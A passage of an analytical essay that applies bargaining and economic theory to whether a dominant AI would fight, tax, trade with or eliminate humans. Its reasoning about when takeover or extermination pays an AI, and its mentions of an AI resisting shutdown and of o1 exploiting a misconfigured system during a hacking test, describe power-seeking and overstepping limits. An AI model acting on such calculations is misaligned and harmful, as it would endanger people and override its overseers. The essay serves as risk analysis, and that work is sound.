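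Avoiding shutdown is also the AI's only motive for fighting in the model, because its reward per step is the same before and after victory. If victory gave it more resources, it could have a reason to fight even when q is zero. At δ = 0.99, the AI would gain from a war that did it no damage if victory raised its reward per step by a little over 1%. At δ = 0.999, an increase of about 0.1% would be enough.

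### When peace costs more than war

In *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, the political scientist Andrew Coe (2012) gives a general explanation of war based on the losses that continue in peacetime. The standard bargaining model assumes that peace involves no losses, but rivals at peace may spend heavily on weapons or impose sanctions. One may also extract tribute from the other, which discourages production. Coe calls this "costly peace." If it destroys more than a war would, no deal can satisfy both sides.

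Suppose peace destroys a share v of everything at stake. Peace then leaves 1 − v to divide, while the two sides together can expect 1 − (a + h) from war. If v is greater than a + h, peace leaves them less than they can expect from war, so any offer that one side would accept instead of fighting gives the other a reason to fight.

Coe's main example is the Iraq War of 2003. After the Gulf War of 1990–91, the United States contained Iraq with economic sanctions, weapons inspections, air patrols and troops stationed nearby. Coe argues that these measures could keep the risk of an Iraqi nuclear weapon low, but only as long as the United States kept paying for them. On this account, the United States invaded when it expected containment to cost more than an invasion.

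Soares's argument about monitoring has the same structure. The AI can pay to watch humans for as long as they exist, or it can pay once to remove them. Suppose that watching them costs 0.1% of its output in every period and that δ is 0.99. The total, valued today, is

0.1% × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1% × 100 = 10% of one period's output.

If victory were certain and meant the AI no longer had to watch anyone, it would prefer any war in which it lost less than a tenth of one period's output. At δ = 0.999, it would be willing to lose an entire period's output.

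Patience has less effect than this suggests, because it raises the value of all the AI's future output, not just the part used for watching. Both are worth 100 times their amount in a single period, so watching still takes 0.1% of everything at stake. Avoiding that loss would not justify a war with a 0.2% chance of defeat. The AI can lose less from a one-off war than from an endless peace, but only if it is extremely likely to win.

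Coe's condition does not count the resources that humans keep as a loss from peace, because humans still use them even though the AI goes without. It does count the harm that war would do to humans. If a is 0.01 and h is 0.2, the condition holds only when peace would destroy more than 21% of everything at stake. But a deal with a dominant AI can fail at a much lower level of destruction, because humans can give up only what they have. With the same a and p = 0.99, the AI would do better by fighting than by accepting even a total surrender if the watching cost were above 2%.

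Coe points out that costly peace also needs explaining. The AI and humans would both be better off if humans built no rivals and the AI stopped watching them. But the two sides can't reach this arrangement if the AI can't trust humans' promises or see what they are doing. These are Fearon's commitment and information problems, and war is one of several ways to respond to them. When war is the response that wastes the least, at least one side gains by fighting, and in a war with a dominant AI, that side would very likely be the AI.

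A war would end the AI's need to watch humans only if it left them unable to build a rival AI, either by killing them or by keeping them from the necessary technology. Seizing territory would not be enough. If the survivors could still build a rival, the victor would have to go on watching them. Coe counts any costs of peace that continue after a war as part of the cost of the war, so the war would have saved the AI little.

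### A sliver of sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* against those who expect superintelligent AIs to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. An AI with a Dyson sphere would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, and Yudkowsky estimates that it would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output by doing so. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the head of LVMH, for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion, which Arnault would not hand over just because the sum is small.

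The figures are right. The Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun. It blocks a disc of sunlight from a sphere of that size, so its share is

(6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. That fraction of $170 billion is $77. Yudkowsky adds that a human body runs on 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone alive. This is also correct, although people need food and not raw sunlight. If crops turned 1% of sunlight into food energy, feeding everyone would take 80,000 gigawatts, which is still less than 0.1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

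Yudkowsky concludes only that having plenty of sunlight wouldn't make an AI want to leave some for humans it doesn't care about, just as a large fortune doesn't make its owner want to spend even a tiny part of it on a particular stranger. The exception is if humans could use the sunlight to make something the AI valued more.

But it does not follow that the AI would gain from a war for the sunlight. The Sun will shine for roughly another 5 billion years. If the AI could eventually collect all of the Sun's output and did not discount the future, it would lose as much energy by leaving the Earth its sunlight for that entire time as by building the collectors 2.3 years later. In the 50-year setback described in the reply to Barnett, the AI would lose 22 times as much energy. If the AI discounted the future by 1% a year, a delay of about a second and a half would outweigh the gain from taking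 the sunlight.

An AI with a much easier method might still take the sunlight. It could keep building collectors until they shaded the Earth, and humans might be unable to resist. The AI would then lose nothing by using force, and leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would take extra effort.

These figures also describe an AI that has already spread into space. Its first factories would probably be on Earth, where the land, energy and materials that humans use would be a large share of what it could reach. If working around humans delayed its early growth by more than 2.3 years, it would lose more from the delay than from letting humans keep their sunlight forever.

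The prize is so large that a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is an expected loss of about twice what the Earth's sunlight is worth. The AI could lose everything in a war, or it could keep the peace and lose everything to a rival that humans built. Either risk could be the smaller one, so the AI would have to compare them.

### Would slight care be enough?

If an AI would lose almost nothing by either fighting humans or leaving them in peace, any preference about what happens to them can decide which it does. An AI indifferent to humans might take the last bit of sunlight, but one that cared even slightly might leave it for them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in an online exchange with Soares.

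Christiano defines kindness as the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. Humans care a little about creatures that have no power over them, and Christiano thinks humans would spend more than a millionth of their resources this way. An AI could supply humans with energy by spending a far smaller share. A billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A trillionth is about 0.2% of that sunlight, but it is still roughly 20 times as much energy as human civilisation uses today.

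Christiano argued that we can't be confident AIs will lack even this much kindness unless we have a reason to think humans are unusual. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we know of, and they are somewhat kind. The more varied and disorderly an AI's preferences are, the more likely it is that one of them is kind. Training would put little pressure on an AI to lose a preference that takes almost nothing to satisfy. AIs also learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and being kind to humans is useful to them during training.

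Christiano summarised Yudkowsky as believing that human kindness has many accidental causes, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand other people, and that the same combination is somewhat unlikely in aliens and almost impossible in AIs. Christiano replied that a long list of separate causes instead suggests that other minds would have their own causes of kindness. He accepted, however, that evolution shaped human preferences before humans were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If they often trained it in situations where kindness was a serious handicap, the kindness would eventually disappear.

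How much a slight preference achieves also depends on how it combines with the AI's other preferences. Suppose that the AI gives human welfare a weight w and its own goal a weight 1 − w. If each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before to both goals, the AI might choose its own share x to maximise

(1 − w) log x + w log(1 − x).

The AI's best choice is to keep a share x = 1 − w of the resources and give humans w, so a weight of one billionth gives humans a billionth of the resources. If the value of the AI's own goal instead rises in proportion to its resources, a weight that small gives humans nothing, because each unit adds more to the AI's total when the AI keeps it. Mohseni's AI has this second kind of goal, which is why the care it needs approaches perfect alignment. Christiano's definition starts from the share the AI would actually give, so it assumes that this problem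 does not arise.

Soares raised a different objection, that an AI could care about what humans want in many ways, most of which would not lead to a future that humans would choose. It might grant every wish, with the result that only the most careful people survived. Or it might find something close to satisfying human wants that it liked better. Soares doubted that people who could satisfy all the desires of fish would do so if they could use the same resources to help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship.

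Christiano thought most helpers would notice if the creatures hated the proposed help and would then try something else, and that they could always leave the creatures alone. The argument moved Soares a little towards thinking that an AI might keep humans alive and reshape them to suit its own preferences. Soares gave this outcome a probability of at least one in a thousand.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that people who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, and argue that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them. It might hold them to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms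 that outnumber every other kind of animal. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and mainly expect that AIs will not acquire such preferences in the first place.

These examples weaken the hope of a good future more than the hope of survival. An AI that kept humans in a small habitat under outdated rules would have little reason to kill them. If humans accepted the habitat because they could not resist, they would be capitulating and then living under a bad peace. But misguided care can also give an AI a reason to use force. An indifferent AI might ignore a war between humans, while one that wanted humans alive but did not value their freedom might step in and confine everyone.

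Christiano still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, mostly for reasons other than complete indifference. People could die in a conflict during the takeover or through rapid industrialisation, and keeping them alive might take a surprising amount of resources. Slight care for humans could lead an AI to spare them if they were defeated or harmless, but it would not outweigh a real danger to the AI's other goals.

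### Goals that can be satisfied

An AI may also have no use for what humans own if its goal is satiable, meaning that it can achieve the goal in full with limited resources. Running one factory and proving one theorem are satiable goals. The sunlight argument applies only to insatiable goals, such as running as many factories as possible, for which more resources always help.

Yudkowsky expects at least some superintelligent AIs to have insatiable goals. If a company built an AI that went off to run on one solar panel, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Training an AI on harder and harder problems also makes it more persistent. Yudkowsky's example is a hacking test that OpenAI gave its o1 model in 2024. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy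 of the program with a command that printed the secret text it was looking for.

This is good evidence of persistence, but an AI can pursue a limited goal persistently. The o1 model needed only one piece of text. Yudkowsky has a better argument for insatiable goals. If training gives an AI a messy mixture of a hundred goals, at least one probably has no upper limit, and a little more energy would always help the AI pursue it. Christiano's argument for kindness has the same form. A mixture of many goals makes both an insatiable goal and some kindness more likely, so the same AI could always have a use for more resources and also slightly prefer to leave humans theirs.

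A satiable goal does not guarantee peace either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only task is to make at least one paperclip. It takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists and to make spares in case it is wrong. Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, thinks the silliness of the example shows that Bostrom imagines takeover costing the AI almost nothing. If takeover had any noticeable cost, being slightly more certain about one paperclip would not be worth it.

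Carlsmith discusses the example in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, which sets out what must be true before an AI would rationally try to take over. The AI must be able to make and carry out plans, and it must consider takeover as one of them. It must also care about what happens in the world over a period long enough to take power and use it. An AI that has five minutes to fetch a cup of coffee gains nothing from a plan that takes a month. If all these conditions hold, five factors determine whether takeover is the AI's best option. Most of them have a counterpart in the bargaining model.

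| Factor | What it measures | In the bargaining model |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction without takeover | How much the AI values its best peaceful option | 1 minus the cost of peace |
| Ambition | How much it values the world it would control after winning | The whole prize, or 1 |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do to win | Part of a |
| Chance of success | How likely the attempt is to work | p |
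| Aversion to failure | How bad a failed attempt would be for it | Defeat is worth 0, before the cost of war |

Suppose an AI values success at 100, its best peaceful option at 99.9 and failure at 0. It should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 99.9%. If it dislikes killing or deceiving people enough to take 0.2 off the value of success, a takeover is worth at most 99.8, and the AI should not try even if it is certain to win. If the peaceful option were worth only 50, the same dislike would make almost no difference.

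Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for expecting AI takeover rely heavily on the AI being able to win very easily and in many ways. An inhibition against lying or killing may block a single route, but an AI with many routes can look for one that its inhibitions don't rule out, perhaps because it has learned a slightly wrong definition of killing. The AI's reason to fight also depends on what it would win. A ruler might like to own a prosperous kingdom but have no interest in one that could be conquered only with nuclear weapons. And an AI that needs help from other AIs would have to share the result with them.

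An AI could take over, in Carlsmith's sense, through war, hacking, manipulation or making demands that humans agree to. An AI that wanted control would choose war only if it expected war to work better than all the other methods.

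## Would humans be worth more to the AI as trading partners?

An AI that could easily win a war might still lose something by it, because people who were dead or ruined could no longer work for it or sell to it. Let g be the value of their work to the AI, as a fraction of everything at stake. Peace is then worth g more to the AI, which does better by fighting only when

cost of peace > (1 − p) + a + g.

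At p = 0.99 and a = 0.01, human work worth 5% would raise the loss the AI would accept for peace from 2% to 7%. Mohseni's model allows for such a contribution but doesn't specify its size. The economic principle of comparative advantage suggests that its value would be above zero even if the AI were better than people at everything.

### Comparative advantage

David Ricardo, a nineteenth-century economist, showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently. The gains depend on comparative advantage, or which country gives up less of one good to make another. Yudkowsky, who thinks the principle offers no protection against a superintelligence, illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

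| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at making both hot dogs and buns. But in the time Freedonia takes to make one hot dog, it could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the time it takes to make one. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hot dog. If Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, each ends up with 30 buns and 30 hot dogs. Compared with making all of its own food, Freedonia saves one hour of work and Sylvania saves five.

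The hot dog example compares trade with no contact. If Freedonia were strong enough to take the 15 hot dogs without paying, it would need to work only 17 hours, saving nine hours instead of the one it saves by trading. It could also take Sylvania's farmland. Yudkowsky gives the historical example of Europeans arriving in the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land the inhabitants lived on.

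*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky, attributes the problem to what each side can do if it doesn't trade. Either of Ricardo's countries can refuse to trade and supply itself, so it never has to accept a deal that makes it worse off. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want each country to make what it was relatively good at. But the Portuguese could no longer refuse, so whether they gained would depend on the dictator.

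Nor does it set a minimum wage when trade is free. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, comparative advantage determines who should do which job, and people can have a job that pays less than they need to live on. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any work people can.)

### Thompson's four cases

A strong AI might still refrain from taking everything if it wanted people to keep producing. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) works out when it would refrain. The AI in the paper doesn't care about people. It wants to make paperclips, which require zinc, and humans own the zinc. The paper considers four cases, each of which gives humans a different way to restrain the AI.

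Suppose the AI wants zinc that humans own, and humans can still punish it for theft, for instance by fining it or limiting its electricity. Unpunished theft is the AI's best outcome, punished theft is its worst, and trade is in between. Humans will punish a theft only if they would lose more from the theft than from punishing it. If they would lose 10 from the theft and 4 from punishing it, the AI expects to be punished, so it buys the zinc. If they would lose 15 from punishing it, they would let the theft pass, so the AI steals.

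Humans could not punish a dominant AI in this way. Thompson therefore supposes that several equally strong AIs each control a territory and that people can move between them. An AI that takes everything loses its people, and their future output, to a rival that takes less. A patient AI takes only as much as it can without driving people away. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". The market fails if the AIs collude. People who leave can also take only their skills with them, not their land.

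For cases where there is only one AI, or where people cannot leave, Thompson turns to an argument about human dictators. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, asked why people in 1920s China seemed to prefer a warlord who taxed them heavily to roving bandits who robbed them and moved on. A bandit who stays takes a share of whatever his subjects produce, so he has what Olson called an "encompassing interest" in their output. He leaves them enough to make work worthwhile and protects them from other thieves. If he takes a third of all income, he gains by paying for a road that raises total income by more than three times its cost.

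In Thompson's version, the AI can take everything at once and get S. People then have little reason to produce more, so it gets only s in each later period. It can instead tax them and get T every period, where T is less than S but more than s. With a discount factor δ, as before, the two policies are worth

taxing: T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ),

stealing: S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs / (1 − δ).

The AI taxes if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs, which rearranges to

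δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

Suppose stealing yields 10 now and 2 in every later period, while taxing yields 6 in every period. The AI taxes if its discount factor δ is at least (10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. At 0.5, both policies are worth 12. At 0.9, taxing is worth 60 and stealing 28.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can back itself up, and therefore expects it to tax humans rather than steal from them. Some researchers have proposed training AIs to care only about the near future, to make them less likely to seek power. Thompson warns against this because a short-sighted AI that was still powerful would have more reason to steal.

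In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. People know this and produce only what they need to live. The AI would gain more by ignoring them than by stealing so little, but it would gain still more by buying a surplus from them, which it can get them to produce by paying in advance. If buying the zinc is worth 8 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6, the AI will pay in advance as long as it values a unit delivered later at least 0.75 (6/8) as much as a unit today.

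The idea comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), which uses the reports of about 20 European travellers to study trade in west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Armed caravans bought ivory, rubber and beeswax from villages too weak to resist them. The villagers kept little in stock and asked for payment before they collected more. The caravans could not steal rubber that was still in the forest, and once they had paid for it, they wanted the villagers alive and well enough to deliver.

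Thompson calls the credit case the bleakest, but in the paper's payoffs people who sell on credit do better than people under the taxing AI, because the AI buying from them pays for what it gets. The case also fits a world of many passing AIs better than a world with one dominant AI, which could come back whenever it liked.

Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot credibly punish the AI, humans have nowhere to flee, and the AI is short-sighted. Humans can neither punish nor escape a single dominant AI, so their remaining safeguard is the AI's patience.

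### How much would a taxing AI leave?

A ruler who wants people to produce still takes as much as he can. In Olson's account, he raises taxes until any further increase would reduce output so much that he would collect less. Suppose an AI taxes people this way, and they produce 100 without taxes and 100(1 − t) at tax rate t. The AI collects 100t(1 − t), which is highest at t = 0.5. At that rate, people produce 50 and the AI takes 25, so they keep 25, compared with 100 without taxes.

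Olson preferred to compare such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, not a wolf. But a rancher also sends cattle to slaughter, and might sell the whole herd if a developer offered enough for the pasture. Thompson accepts that the taxing AI could enslave people, which would be very bad even without any fighting. As a "rational slave-owner", it would provide food, healthcare and schooling where these raised output, and avoid cruelty that lowered it. It would have less reason to look after people too old or ill to work.

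In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen questioned whether real dictators behave as Olson supposed. Stalin and Mao were stationary bandits in Olson's sense, but they did not simply maximise what they could collect. An AI with a fixed goal might come closer to Olson's calculating ruler, but it would calculate how to achieve that goal, and people's output would matter to it only as one of several possible means.

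### When patience stops helping

In the taxing case, s is what the AI can still take from people who have lost their reason to work. But a dominant AI could instead remove the people and use their land, energy and mines itself. Let r be what it would then get in each later period. If r is larger than s, r replaces s in the condition. With S = 10 and T = 6, as before, the AI needs the following patience to prefer taxing.

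| What the AI gets per period by using the resources itself (r) | Lowest discount factor at which it taxes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 5.9 | 0.98 |
| 6 or more | It never taxes |

Once the AI can get more from the resources than it can collect from the people living on them, greater patience doesn't protect those people and can even hurt them. Suppose the AI can collect 6 per period by taxing people, or spend ten periods replacing their labour, earning nothing in that time and 8 per period from then on. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, replacing them is worth about 28 and taxing them is worth 60, so the AI keeps them. At δ = 0.99, replacing them is worth about 724 and taxing them 600, so it replaces them. Thompson's warning about short-sighted AIs holds only if supporting people remains the best use of the resources they consume.

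The credit case has the same gap. People can refuse to dig up zinc, but they can't withhold land, sunlight or their own bodies, which already exist. Leeson found that credit gave little protection against caravans that wanted slaves. Travellers rarely mentioned credit agreements before 1850 but often did afterwards, as the slave trade declined and caravans turned to ivory, rubber and wax. Villages whose wealth was in people and livestock also stayed exposed to impatient caravans, and they charged peaceful caravans tribute to make up for what the others stole.

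According to Olson's article, hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own needs to support the guards. So a dominant AI would keep people for their work only if they produced more than it took to feed, house and supervise them, and more than the AI could produce with the same resources.

Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that has no use for human resources but harms people as a side effect, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests that people could offer it something in return for stopping. But a self-sufficient AI may not want anything they have.

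### Could an AI do without human work?

Thompson thinks people would stay useful because of comparative advantage. The AI might be better at mining zinc, but its processing power could be worth more in interstellar engineering, so it would leave the mining to people. This holds while the AI's processing power is scarce. If the AI could turn the miners' energy into more processing power, it could do both jobs.

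Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, modelled an economy in which computers can do any job given enough computing power (compute). A worker is then worth at most the compute needed to replace him. Wages stay above zero because compute has other uses, and on average they are higher than before AGI. But wages don't grow with compute as the economy does, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. In Ricardo's model of trade, two countries specialise in different goods, but Restrepo notes that a large enough partner makes both goods itself.

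Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second and that all computers together could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. At the higher figure, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁷, about one part in 10²⁶ of that total. If g were this small, human work would be worth far less to the AI than even the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Human work could be worth having even as a tiny part of the economy if it used none of the AI's resources. But Restrepo takes the number of workers as given and doesn't subtract their land and food from what they produce. Yudkowsky criticises the textbook version of comparative advantage on the same grounds, because it assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist.

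By a rough calculation, a human brain might do more computation than AI chips could do with the sunlight used to grow that person's food. At the crop efficiency of 1% assumed earlier, one person's food takes 10 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels converting 20% of that sunlight would supply 2 kilowatts of electricity. Current AI chips perform on the order of 10¹⁵ calculations per second for each kilowatt, so the panels would power about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second. By Restrepo's figures, a brain does 5 to 500 times as many.

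On this measure, people are still a better use of sunlight than AI, but that may not last. *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023 on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. If the energy required fell as quickly, even a 500-fold gap would close in about two and a half years. An AI can also often do a job with much less computation than a brain uses, as a pocket calculator does with arithmetic.

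Physical work could take longer to automate. Seeing, moving and handling objects has often been harder for computers than mathematics, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this to Restrepo's model and finds that people could keep essential physical jobs for a long time if replacing them took enough compute, and for ever if the total supply of compute stopped growing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects people to remain useful for checking the work of AIs and for judgement in situations where nobody can know the odds, but calls this last advantage "strictly provisional".

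These arguments give the AI a reason to keep some people for some time. If it needed a million electricians, it would have a reason to support them and whoever trained or fed them, but not the rest of the population.

Human governments may face a milder form of the same change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that as AI produces more of a country's output and tax revenue, the state will depend less on its citizens and have less reason to invest in them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares this with countries that depend on oil revenue. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Governments in those two countries have spent oil money on their citizens without depending on their labour. But rulers may do this partly because they fear a revolt, and a dominant AI would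 have little to fear from one.

### Property and horses

Barnett expects trade and compromise to restrain AIs, but he does not expect human labour to keep its value. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that AGI could push wages below what people need to survive. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) answer that people also earn income from investments, so most could become much richer even as their wages collapsed.

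People would then live off income from their property, as Hanson also suggested, but property is easier to steal than labour. The United States could probably defeat Mexico's army, but most of what Mexico produces comes from the work of its people. An occupier would find them hard to control and would lose a trading partner. If AIs did the work instead, most of the value would be in land, mines, power stations and computers. An invader could seize these and run them with copies of its own AIs, so it would gain through war the things it used to buy.

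Expensive labour is only part of the reason countries keep the peace. Laws, long-distance trade and communication also help, and they could still do so between countries of similar strength when AIs do the work. But they wouldn't restrain a dominant AI that could break the law or end the trade and communication without losing anything.

Horses, which Mohseni also cites, are the usual example of workers whose labour came to be worth less than their upkeep. Since 1890, according to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, their numbers have fallen by 40% worldwide and by 90% in Europe. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work, so an owner could always have found work for one at a low enough price. But once there were tractors and lorries, that price no longer covered the horse's feed, so nobody had a reason to breed more.

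Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, own shares, vote and go to court, which could help them. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* stresses that horses never agreed to work for their owners and could not leave. But people would be much closer to that position if no one upheld their rights.

In a similar exchange in the comments on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one commenter argued that if AIs were perfect substitutes for people and needed fewer resources, it would make more sense to use those resources for more AIs. The reply was that perfect substitution is "a very big if", since a job often involves more than its narrow description. For instance, customers may want a human athlete or therapist. That preference could keep people employed by other people, but it gives the AI a reason to preserve them only if the AI also wants work done by humans, or wants something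 from the customers.

### Would we trade with ants?

Humans don't trade with ants, and people often cite this when they expect no trade with a superintelligence. Katja Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thinks the reason is that humans can't tell ants what they want or offer them something in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. They could otherwise do many useful jobs, such as cleaning pipes or finding leaks inside walls, and humans can't force them to do this work.

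Grace estimates what a deal with ants might look like. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar. Grace raises the payment to $5 to tempt the ants away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a small carcass at about 70 grams a day, and a small cafeteria probably drops less than 50 grams of crumbs. So the ants could clean the cafeteria floor for $5 a day, while light cleaning by people costs about $35 an hour in the United States.

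An AI could talk to people, so an inability to communicate would not prevent a deal. Grace concedes that AI will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, and that people would then be less useful to it than talking ants would be to us. But Grace doubts that this has to happen at the same time as AI becomes very powerful, and expects people to keep some niche uses for a while.

One objection is that ants wouldn't understand most jobs even if they had a language. They couldn't report on a shipyard because they don't know what a submarine is, and people might understand an AI's projects just as poorly. Grace replies that simple deals need few shared ideas. "Leave the house and we will put honey in the garden" would benefit both sides. This is true, but a promise to get out of the AI's way adds nothing to the leverage people already have, and people would need somewhere to go.

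Another objection is that ants would offer a skill humans lack, because humans can't build machines as small and capable as ants. An AI that could build good robots might not need human manual labor in the same way.

In a related argument, Barnett says that people and mosquitoes would both gain from a deal in which people supplied stored blood and mosquitoes never bit anyone. Mosquitoes would get a steady supply of food, and people would avoid bites and the diseases mosquitoes carry. People are vastly stronger, but the obstacle to such a deal is that mosquitoes cannot agree to one.

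A critic answered that people may soon be able to wipe out mosquitoes and might do so even if they could trade with them. Barnett replied that people would choose whichever method cost less, so being able to wipe out mosquitoes would not be reason enough to do it. Progress that made eradication cheaper would probably also make it cheaper to pay mosquitoes in stored blood, so a deal could remain the better choice. Anyone who expects otherwise has to explain why the cost of eradication would fall faster than the cost of the blood.

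Barnett's reply is sound if killing and paying are the only two costs. But the critic pointed out that an AI would bear the cost of killing humans only once and could then use their land and energy forever. Suppose that eradication costs 50, a lifetime of payments costs 10, and the resources the weaker side occupies are worth 5 to the stronger side. Peace then costs 10 + 5 = 15, so the stronger side pays. If progress makes both killing and paying ten times cheaper, eradication costs 5 and peace costs 1 + 5 = 6, so the stronger side kills. Its decision changes because the resources keep their value while the costs of killing and paying fall at the same rate.

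This matters little for mosquitoes, because people want almost nothing that mosquitoes occupy. Barnett used them only to refute the general claim that the strong never trade with the weak, and said that a conclusion about AI would need further argument. The same progress that made it easier for the AI to kill humans or pay them could also make the resources humans hold more valuable to it, because it would have found better uses for them.

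## Can war start by mistake when one side is far stronger?

So far, we have assumed that the AI and humans both know each side's odds of winning a war and how much the war would harm each side. With that knowledge, humans usually give in to a dominant AI. If one side knows something the other doesn't, they can fight even though some division of what they are disputing would have left both better off.

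### When the two sides disagree about the odds

The AI will not settle for less than its own estimate of p, minus a. Humans will not give up more than their own estimate of p, plus h. No deal exists when

AI's estimate of p − humans' estimate of p > a + h.

Suppose both people in Fearon's $100 example are certain they would win. Each then expects to gain $80 from a fight, and $100 is not enough to give them both $80.

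In the discussion under Leong's post, Wei Dai gave the example of an AI that thinks it would win with 99% probability, while humans think they have an even chance. The two estimates of p differ by 0.49, so war follows if the two costs sum to less than that. At a = 0.01 and h = 0.2, they sum to 0.21. The AI then demands at least 0.98, but humans will give up at most 0.7. If the AI is right, humans fight with a 1% chance of winning because they think their chance is 50%.

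As the AI's cost of war, a, falls, the two sides can disagree less before a deal becomes impossible, but the humans' cost, h, still leaves some room for error. With the same costs, humans would have to put the AI's chances of winning below 78% for war to start. If war cost humans nothing either, an estimate of 97% would be low enough to start a war. Humans who overestimate the AI's chances give up more than they need to, but their mistake doesn't lead to war.

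Barnett replied that people are already irrational, yet most of the world is at peace at any given time, so replacing one irrational side with a more rational one should not make war more likely. Wei Dai answered that people can learn from many past wars among humans but from none with AIs, so their estimates of such a war are likely to be much worse. This fits the condition above, because an accurate AI does not close the gap if humans are badly wrong.

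Fully rational sides with the same information would reach the same estimate of each side's odds of victory. Fearon therefore attributes the disagreement to limited rationality when leaders believe their own propaganda or analysts read the same complicated facts differently. Fully rational sides can disagree only if they have private information, and even then each should doubt its own estimate, because the other may know something it doesn't. Humans facing an AI that refuses to back down, for example, should wonder why it is so confident. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had revised their estimate of the odds this way during a crisis, although they often changed their minds about a rival's willingness to fight.

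The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows how far apart two sides' estimates of their chances can be. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought Russia would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians saw no need to concede anything to a weaker power, and Japan went on to attack and win the war.

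### Asking for too much

War can also begin when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose the AI makes a single demand for a share x, and humans must accept it or fight. Both sides know p and a, but only humans know h. The AI considers all values of h between 0 and H equally likely.

Humans fight if x is greater than p + h, which means that h is less than x − p. The chance of this is (x − p)/H. If y is the amount the AI asks for above p, then x = p + y and the risk of war is y/H. The AI gets p + y if humans accept and p − a if they fight, so its expected payoff is

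(p + y)(1 − y/H) + (p − a)(y/H) = p + y − y(y + a)/H.

A larger y brings the AI more if humans accept but makes them more likely to fight. The payoff is highest at y = (H − a)/2, where

risk of war = (1 − a/H)/2.

If p = 0.6 and H = 0.4, then at a = 0.4 the AI demands 0.6 and there is no risk of war. At a = 0.2, it demands 0.7 and the risk is 25%. At a = 0, it demands 0.8 and the risk is 50%. Fearon proved more generally that, for a broad range of beliefs about the weaker side's costs, if the side making the demand has little to lose by fighting, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

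The AI risks war deliberately. At a = 0, it could ask for 0.6 and be sure of getting it. If it asks for 0.8 instead, it gets 0.8 half the time and a war worth 0.6 to it the other half, for an average of 0.7. If war comes, the AI has misjudged these particular humans, but it would make the same demand again with the same information.

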